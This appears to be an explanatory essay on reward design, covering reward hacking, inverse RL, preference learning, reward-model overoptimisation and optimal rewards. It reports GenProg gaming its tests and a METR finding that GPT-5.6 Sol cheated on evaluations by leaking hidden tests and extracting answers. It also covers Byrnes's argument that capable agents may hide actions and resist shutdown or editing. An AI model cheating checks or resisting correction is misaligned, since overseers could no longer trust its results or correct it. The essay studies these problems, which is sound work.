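If the forager can only choose among the first three policies, the proxy is unhackable. Switching from staying at home to bringing either kind of berry raises both rewards, and switching between colours leaves the proxy unchanged. But if the forager can also choose at random, it can switch from the fourth policy to always bringing a blue berry, which raises the proxy from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 1.2 to 1.

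Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, then two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so an agent can nearly always mix actions in proportions that raise one expected reward and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues also show that a reward is usually still hackable if it only leaves out a few terms, or only ignores small differences between outcomes, as the berry proxy does.

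The definition is very strict, however. A single bad switch between two policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never make that switch and however little the designer would lose by it. A forager that fully maximised the berry proxy would always bring a berry, so the owner would get at least half of the best possible result. In *CoastRunners*, the agent that maximised the score didn't finish the race. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases, so designers still have to find out how much they would lose on their own task.

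### Rewards that a program checks

Engineers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to write code and solve math problems, and the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer. For code, the checks are usually unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the output. A person has to write these tests and can get them wrong, even though they look more objective than points for berries or damage.

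GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, used the number of tests passed as its fitness function. In one experiment, it had to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which it and all its rivals got perfect scores. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues report that in each case the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding the behaviour.

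The sorting tests were incomplete because they didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Checking both the order and the numbers is enough for sorting, but few programs can be specified so briefly. Dharna and colleagues note that language models can write code that passes its tests but still has subtle security flaws. The deleted files show a different weakness, which is that the program being tested had access to the answers used to check it. Tests can also reject correct work. For example, a test might accept only an alphabetical list of names when the instructions don't specify an order. Using that test as a reward would train a model to guess the test writer's preferences.

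Evaluators who test finished models face the same difficulties. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

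| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's ability, and its tasks don't give reliable measurements anywhere near 270 hours. Discarding the attempts with detected cheating also leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it doesn't give the rate and believes that prompts and task wording can affect it.

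These tests were evaluations, not training rewards, so they don't show what OpenAI rewarded during training. But if a test that gives full marks to undetected cheating were used as a reward, the model would learn to cheat more often.

### Where hand-written objectives work

Some hand-written objectives have worked extremely well. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was trained to win games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, although players learn from childhood to play that move only on the third or fourth. The move helped it win, and Go players have since taken up the idea. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own. A reward with a term for good form, like a behavioural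 fitness function, would have discouraged both the shoulder hit and the new openings.

The rules of Go define winning completely, so a reward for winning needs no proxy. A computer can also run the real game, whereas a robot simulator only approximates physics. Self-play largely avoids the bootstrap problem, because even a very weak player wins about half its games against a copy of itself. Dharna and colleagues describe similar results in poker, where the program Libratus beat champion players in 2017 with unusually large bets that top players did not use at the time.

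Even a clear rule for winning can fail as an objective if the software around the game has weaknesses. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row on a board with no edges. One evolved player won many games by placing a piece extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to expand their stored boards to include the piece, so they crashed and forfeited. These wins were valid under the competition's rules, but they weren't what the organisers had intended.

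Mathematical proofs have the same advantage as Go if they are written in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Elegance and resemblance to known arguments don't affect the result, so a learning system can look for proofs that no person would have tried. But someone still has to translate the theorem into the formal language. If they leave out a condition or define a term too loosely, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different and much easier statement.

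## Can the objective be learned from people?

People who can't write a correct reward function for a task can often still do the task, or tell a good attempt from a bad one. Researchers have therefore tried to work out the reward function from what people do or choose, and even from the flawed rewards they write.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning normally finds a policy for a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for this inference in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped to use it to teach agents skills from an expert's example and to find out what reward an animal or other natural system is maximising.

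In the simplest version, the engineer knows the expert's whole policy and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The engineer also assumes that the expert acts optimally, so in every state, no other action would have led to more future reward than the one the expert took. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert collects the current state's reward whatever they do next, and only the next states matter. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition:

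$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

Here $a^*$ is the expert's action, $a$ is any other action, $P$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$, and $V$ is the value of that state under the expert's policy. Values are discounted sums of rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a computer can search for rewards that satisfy all of them.

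Suppose an expert forager stands at a fork between a berry bush and a pond, always goes to the bush, and would stay at whichever place it reached. The inequality only requires that the bush's reward be at least as high as the pond's. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 100 and −100, or 0 and 0. The Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that engineers need a further rule to choose among these. One rule picks the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives the bush 1 and the pond −1, even if the expert only slightly preferred berries. Watching the expert in other places, for instance where the pond is much closer than the bush, would narrow the range of possible rewards.

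Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer already knows. They had in mind tasks like driving, where people find it hard to say how to trade speed against safety. The designer doesn't have to choose the weights but still has to list the features, and the algorithm can't learn that a driver cares about cyclists if no feature represents them.

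Real experts also make mistakes. A common remedy is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Better choices are then more likely, and an occasional mistake does little to distort the inferred objective. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated mistakes do distort it. Someone who buys a chocolate bar at every checkout and regrets it every time would appear to value chocolate highly.

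### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward function written by an engineer is also evidence of what the engineer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The engineer expects only dirt and grass, so the reward contains no penalty for lava. A robot that takes this reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

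In inverse reward design, the robot assumes only that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment for which the engineer wrote it. It considers many candidates for the true reward and works out how likely the engineer would have been to write this reward if each candidate were true:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

The weights $w$ define a candidate, with one weight for each feature, such as squares of grass crossed. The vector $\tilde\phi$ contains the average amount of each feature that a robot following the written reward would encounter in the training environment. The product of $w$ and $\tilde\phi$ is how well that robot would do if the candidate were true. The number $\beta$ represents how good the engineer is at designing rewards. The robot compares the written reward with others the engineer could have written, then uses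 Bayes' rule to get a probability for each candidate.

Two candidates might differ only in their reward for lava, with one giving 0 and the other −10. The training environment has no lava, so the written reward is equally likely under both, and the robot cannot tell which is right. It does learn about grass, because a different written reward would have been more likely under a candidate that rewarded crossing grass.

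The robot then plans for the worst candidate objective that it still considers plausible. If a shortcut saves 3 points' worth of steps but crosses two squares of lava, taking it gains 3 points under one candidate and loses 17 under the other, so the robot goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. It still avoided lava more often than a robot that took the written reward literally. All methods did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

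Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would also make their robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest that it should ask the engineer instead. They did not test the method on mistaken rewards written by real designers. The experts in the study by Booth and colleagues often wrote rewards that were wrong even for the environment they were designing for, which inverse reward design assumes is rare. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that the set of rewards the engineer chose from and the agent's behavior under the chosen reward are known, so someone has to supply these as well. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the same idea to make the engineer's job easier. The engineer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them by treating each one as evidence about a single true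 reward.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

Few people could show a simulated hopping robot how to do a backflip by controlling its joints, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on this kind of judgement. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted in its environment and learned by reinforcement, using rewards predicted by a reward model.
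2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

To connect rewards with choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the total rewards predicted for clips A and B, then

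$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If the predicted rewards total 3 for A and 2 for B, the formula gives A a probability of $e^3/(e^3 + e^2)$, or about 0.73. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, and picking B also changes the predicted totals more. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, so the model can learn differences in reward from comparisons, but not a zero point.

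On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results, and the agent never learned to beat the first level of *Q\*bert*. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience, because the reward model scored the rest.

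The timing of the comparisons mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from clips of the agent's early, unskilled play, which was nothing like its later play.

### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

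To infer what people want from what they do, a method has to assume something about how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent this link as a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. They show that without assumptions about the planner, behaviour fits any reward function at all. An owner who always walks to the berry bush fits each of these descriptions:

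| Reward for reaching the bush | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 | Always chooses the best available action |
| −1 | Always chooses the worst available action |
| 0 | Walks to the bush whatever the reward is |

The reversal works for any person. For a planner $p$, define an opposite planner $-p$ that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

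The two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the owner for longer or in more places doesn't distinguish them. The ambiguity at the fork was milder, because the engineer assumed the expert was rational, and more observations could narrow the range.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove that reversing a reward and planner takes very little extra code, and that descriptions like the fixed habit in the last row are among the shortest that fit. A realistic description is probably much longer, because it has to say how each bias works. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with qualitative arguments and label it a conjecture. One such bias is that people offer more or less for goods after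 thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the correct description is the shortest. That is true, but picking such a language would require already knowing the correct description. Another reply is that biases may be sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power, given the environments in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could in principle provide assumptions about planners, but would be extremely hard in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

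People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, which is the best evidence that the problem is manageable. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. Researchers can build some of them into their models. Some have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Others start from a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the person's systematic mistakes.

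The Bradley-Terry formula also contains a normative assumption, that raters are more likely to choose the clip they prefer. If they reliably chose the one they liked less, the reward model would learn the exact negative of what they wanted. Few engineers need to worry about that, but ordinary cases are harder, such as deciding whether someone who keeps buying chocolate is giving in to temptation or simply likes it.

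### What happens when an agent optimises a reward model

Even if raters choose sensibly, a reward model only approximates their judgement, and an agent can game it as it can game a hand-written reward. Measuring the damage requires knowing the true reward, but asking people about every answer is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label pairs of answers written by a language model and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

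They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far this shifted the answers, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$, it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score:

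$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
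| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's own score rises all the way down this table. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers with a proxy score 2 points above the mean would then have gold scores averaging 1 point above the mean. Selecting harder on the proxy score would still raise the gold score, but by less than the proxy score. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues infer that the errors were not of this simple kind.

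Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. Some engineers avoid a separate reward model by training the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with this method, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well. The study had no gold model, so it used GPT-4, another language model, to judge the answers.

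Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They model the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If people make $M$ comparisons, they judge at most $2M$ answers, and even a perfect choice among $2M$ random draws is only modestly better than average. If every answer could serve for every prompt, the average gain is at most

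$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2M)\}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. Real prompts call for different answers, which lowers the bound further.

Because of the logarithm, extra data has little effect. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 11%. When Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. However, their theory assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about which answers are good. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as their agent improved, so the theory doesn't show that such feedback has the same limit.

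### Questions, raters, errors and when to stop

Researchers still have to decide what to ask the raters. Christiano and colleagues gave their raters one or two sentences of instructions per task. For a four-legged simulated robot, they told raters to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, and agents then did significantly better than with perfectly accurate comparisons based on the true reward. The instruction added a useful hint, much as an engineer adds a shaping reward. The researchers also had to choose the clip length. Single frames took far more comparisons to get the same result, while short clips of *Q\*bert* may have been too confusing to judge. To save raters' time, they asked about pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

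The choice of raters also matters. In the racing game *Enduro*, people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent learned better from their feedback than from the game's score with the same learning algorithm. On most other games, human comparisons were about as useful as perfect ones or somewhat less useful, perhaps because contractors made errors or disagreed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and in which the order of questions changed how people reported their own values. If an AI judge replaces people, somebody still has to choose the judge. If that person also gives the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, part of the objective is hand-written again.

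Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. If one clip leads by 5 points, the plain formula gives a probability of 0.993 that the rater picks it, and the adjusted one gives 0.944. An odd choice therefore changes the reward model less, since it may be a slip. But the adjustment covers only random slips. If raters consistently preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, the reward model would still learn to reward length.

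Someone also has to decide when to stop training. In practice there is no gold model, and the proxy's score can't show when to stop because it keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. Many engineers add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but an engineer still needs fresh judgements from people to find the right initial limit.

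### Rewards measured in the world

A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls this prejudgement and argues that it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. Most Go players, for example, would probably have marked AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line as a mistake. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions instead. For a cake recipe, that means learning from whether people who ate the cake found it tasty, rather than from an expert's approval of the recipe.

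The world is full of measurable quantities, such as exam results, energy consumption and profit, but it is difficult to choose which of them to reward. Silver and Sutton sketch one solution, in which a user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns relevant measurements, perhaps the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps, into a reward from which the agent learns. From time to time the user says how satisfied they are, and the network changes how it selects and combines the measurements. User satisfaction thus serves as an outer metric, and a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton describe the proposal in a few paragraphs, without an experiment, and say that other approaches may also work.

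Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on how to give such agents safe motives, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that agents of this kind are coming and could become extremely capable, but he objects to the reward. A capable agent rewarded for a user's fitness data might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise all day. Byrnes interprets the proposal as a system that uses the user's feedback to set the weights on, say, 100 measurements. He argues that a clever method of choosing weights doesn't help if every possible set would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible, and he calls the space of options a "100-dimensional snake pit".

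A user's objection to forced exercise should lead the network to change the reward, but Byrnes expects this kind of correction to fail once an agent can foresee it. He argues that an agent that plans well will treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle and may hide what it is doing. He accepts that engineers can correct today's agents, as when they notice a boat going in circles and rewrite its reward. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes's argument depends on the claim that every set of weights is bad, which he supports with examples but doesn't prove. Silver and Sutton don't explain how the feedback would keep working if the agent had learned to influence the user who gives it.

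A reader commented that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable agents. Byrnes replied that he expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon and without new ideas, since lying and cheating are easy to penalise. But he thought this would not solve the problem for agents that learn almost everything by reinforcement. His prediction about companies now looks too optimistic, given how often METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

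Byrnes still thinks a safe reward function probably exists. Some people are both highly capable and kind, so he reasons that the human brain's own reward function must contain something that makes other people's welfare feel good in itself. He has been trying to work out what it is, and says nobody yet knows.

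## Why can the best reward differ from fitness?

If Byrnes is right, the human brain rewards people for the welfare of others, although natural selection depends only on the descendants people leave. Food, warmth and play also feel good in themselves. An animal rewarded only for having offspring would pursue everything else as a means to that end. Researchers in reinforcement learning and in economics have each explained why such an animal would often leave fewer offspring than one with more varied rewards. Both explanations start from limits on what the animal can learn, remember and foresee.

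### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the question as a search. They take a particular learner, the environments it might be born into and a fitness function, and look for the reward function whose learner ends up fittest on average:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

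In the formula, a history $h$ is everything that happens in one lifetime, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. $A$ is the learner, including its algorithm, settings and what it can remember, and $A(r_A)$ is the same learner with the reward function $r_A$. The term $\langle A(r_A), E\rangle$ is that learner living in environment $E$. Chance affects each lifetime, so the inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the lifetimes the learner could have in that environment. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over environments, which occur with probabilities $P$. $R_A$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, and $\arg\max$ picks the one with the highest average fitness.

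The formula doesn't include the total reward the learner collects. A reward function affects the result only through the behaviour the learner acquires under it.

The set of rewards $R_A$ has to include the one that translates fitness most directly, such as 1 for each birth. The best reward in the set therefore does at least as well as the fitness-based one by definition. This doesn't show that any other reward does better.

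### Why a short-sighted agent needs a bonus

The best reward can differ from fitness even in a corridor of six cells. Food lies in cell 6. The agent starts in cell 1, where it can only move right, and in cells 2 to 5 it can move either way. The sooner it eats, the fitter it is. It knows where each move leads, but it plans only two steps ahead and chooses at random between plans that look equally good.

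Suppose eating gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any. In the first three cells, no two-step plan reaches the food, so every plan looks worthless and the agent wanders. From cell 4 it can see that two moves right will reach the food. Let $h_k$ be the average number of steps it takes to get from cell $k$ to cell 4. Then

$$h_1 = 1 + h_2 \qquad h_2 = 1 + \tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_3 \qquad h_3 = 1 + \tfrac12 h_2$$

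The solution is $h_1 = 9$, $h_2 = 8$ and $h_3 = 5$. The agent takes 9 steps on average to reach cell 4 and 2 more to reach the food, for a total of 11.

Now add a bonus of $0.1/(1+n)$ for entering a cell that the agent has already been in $n$ times. In cell 2, a plan to move right twice reaches two new cells and earns $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. A plan to move left and then right returns to cells 1 and 2 and earns $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$. The agent moves right, does the same in cell 3 for the same reason, and sees the food from cell 4. It eats after 5 steps, the fewest possible. Visiting new cells adds nothing to the agent's fitness, but the bonus gives the agent a reason to choose one direction when the food is too far away to affect its plans.

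### Boxes, water and worms

Singh, Lewis and Barto's first experiment used much the same food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues later used to test human experts, but with lives of 75,000 steps. Only steps without hunger counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. With larger penalties, agents kept their thirst down but ate too rarely.

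In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues describe an experiment with two boxes on a similar grid, where walls with gaps in them formed four rooms. The boxes stood in two of the four corners. Their positions stayed the same for a whole life but differed between lives. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat on the next step or the food escaped. Open boxes closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal added 1 to fitness.

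The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Its reward could depend on whether it was hungry and on the state of both boxes, but not on where it was. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 such reward functions under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other they lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward functions were:

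| Situation | Food throughout | No food in first half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

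A fitness-based reward gives one value when the agent has just eaten and a lower value otherwise. The best rewards also gave a hungry agent a higher value when it had just opened a box. In the condition without early food, this led agents to practise opening boxes for 10,000 steps with no benefit to their fitness. When food appeared, they ate at a nearly constant rate from the start, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

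The best reward also led agents to run between the two boxes and eat from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited near one box for it to close. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

Even among fitness-based rewards, setting the reward for "everything else" to zero gave much lower fitness than setting it slightly below zero, although the best policy is the same either way. The agent's estimates start near zero. If each hungry step gives a slightly negative reward, the estimates for actions it has tried fall below those for untried actions, so it explores. A reward of zero doesn't encourage exploration in this way.

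The foraging experiment in the same paper used a different kind of learner. Walls divided a three-by-three grid into three dead-end corridors, and a worm lay at the end of one of them. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it. It built a statistical model of its world and used it to plan as far ahead as it needed, but the model predicted what would happen next from the current observation alone, ignoring where the agent had just been.

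Singh and colleagues considered rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for taking an action that the agent had not taken recently in its current state. The second part is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since it last did so. It is 0 for an action repeated immediately and 0.98 after 50 steps. Over lives of 10,000 steps, the agents ate this many worms on average:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
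|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Once it found a worm, its model kept predicting worms in that place. Failed visits lowered the prediction but never brought it to zero, and the model contained no other way to get food, so the agent kept returning there even though the new worm was always somewhere else. The best reward made the agent keep visiting all three corridors throughout its life, although it didn't correct the model.

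Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best. In the foraging world, the problem was the policy that the agent calculated to be best, so this kind of shaping could not have produced this result. The effect of shaping also fades as the agent learns, as the effect of an initial estimate does. In the box experiment, the effect of a shaping bonus for opening boxes might have faded before any food arrived.

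Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an animal does something for its own sake, and extrinsically motivated when it acts for a particular outcome such as food. In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates the two. In their experiments, the same search produced rewards for eating and rewards for opening boxes or varying actions. Eating led to fitness directly and opening boxes led to it indirectly, so Singh and colleagues place rewards on a continuum. Even sex only predicts the long-run survival of an animal's genes, though more directly than childhood play does.

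These experiments show that a large difference is possible, but they can't show how common it is. Singh and colleagues set the rate at which boxes closed so that the agent would benefit from using both, and they offered the foraging agent a reward for neglected actions because they expected exploration to help. The search also took a great deal of computation. Testing 54,000 reward functions for two million steps each takes 108 billion steps, and they repeated this for several settings of the learner.

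### Rewards that compensate for limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the same idea to engineering. They argue that an agent's reward should often differ from its designer's goal because real agents are limited. Their first experiment used the worms again, but they let the agent see where the worm was and limited how far ahead it could plan. They searched for the best reward at each planning depth from 0 to 9.

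At depth 0 the agent acted at random, so its reward made no difference. At depth 8 it could plan all the way to the worm from anywhere, and no reward did better than one for worms alone. At the depths in between, the optimised reward helped, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

The corridor follows the same pattern. An agent that plans $d$ steps ahead, with a reward only for food, wanders until it is $d$ cells away and then walks straight there. The wandering takes $(5-d)^2$ steps on average, and the walk takes $d$:

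| Steps planned ahead | Food reward only | With bonus for less-visited cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 17 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differed from the designer's goal, and that the benefit of such a reward shrinks as designers can choose from a wider range of agents.

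Lifting a limit on the agent can also help more than compensating for it with the reward. In longer runs of the experiment with invisible worms, the best reward yielded 0.075 worms per step, while an agent that could keep track of which corridors it had checked got 0.115. A designer should therefore compensate only when they don't know how to lift the limit or lack the computing power to do so.

The best reward depends on the agent's limitations. In one of Sorg and colleagues' worlds, a dark room covered two cells in the middle of the grid, and the agent could not tell which cell it was in. With a reward only for worms, it kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised the agent for being in places where its model had recently predicted badly and gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions.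 The agent then walked around the room, and its rate rose from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, almost as high as the best detour allows. In a second world, a fan blew the agent back whenever it tried the short route. The reward optimised for the dark room worked nearly as well there as one optimised for the fan, and so did a version with rounded numbers. The obstacles differed, but the same learner's model made wrong predictions in both worlds.

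### Why selection would produce tastes

Economists represent what people want with a utility function, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and usually take that function as given. Some have asked why evolution would produce one. Natural selection could instead have produced a fixed response to each situation, but an animal that distinguishes 20 yes-or-no features would need more than a million responses, and it would still have none for a food its ancestors never met.

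Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies this with a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, as a forager does among unfamiliar berry patches. He shows that if the forager's utility reflects the expected offspring from each result, a simple rule of thumb adapts quickly to any payoffs, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that is best for selection under all possible payoffs must behave as if it had this utility function. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe the result as a partial decentralisation of control, in which individuals inherit what counts as good and work out how to get it.

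The converse depends heavily on the words "all possible payoffs". If generations of animals face the same few situations, fixed responses may do just as well. People, for example, blink and freeze without weighing the consequences. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary theory, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different when they are considered.

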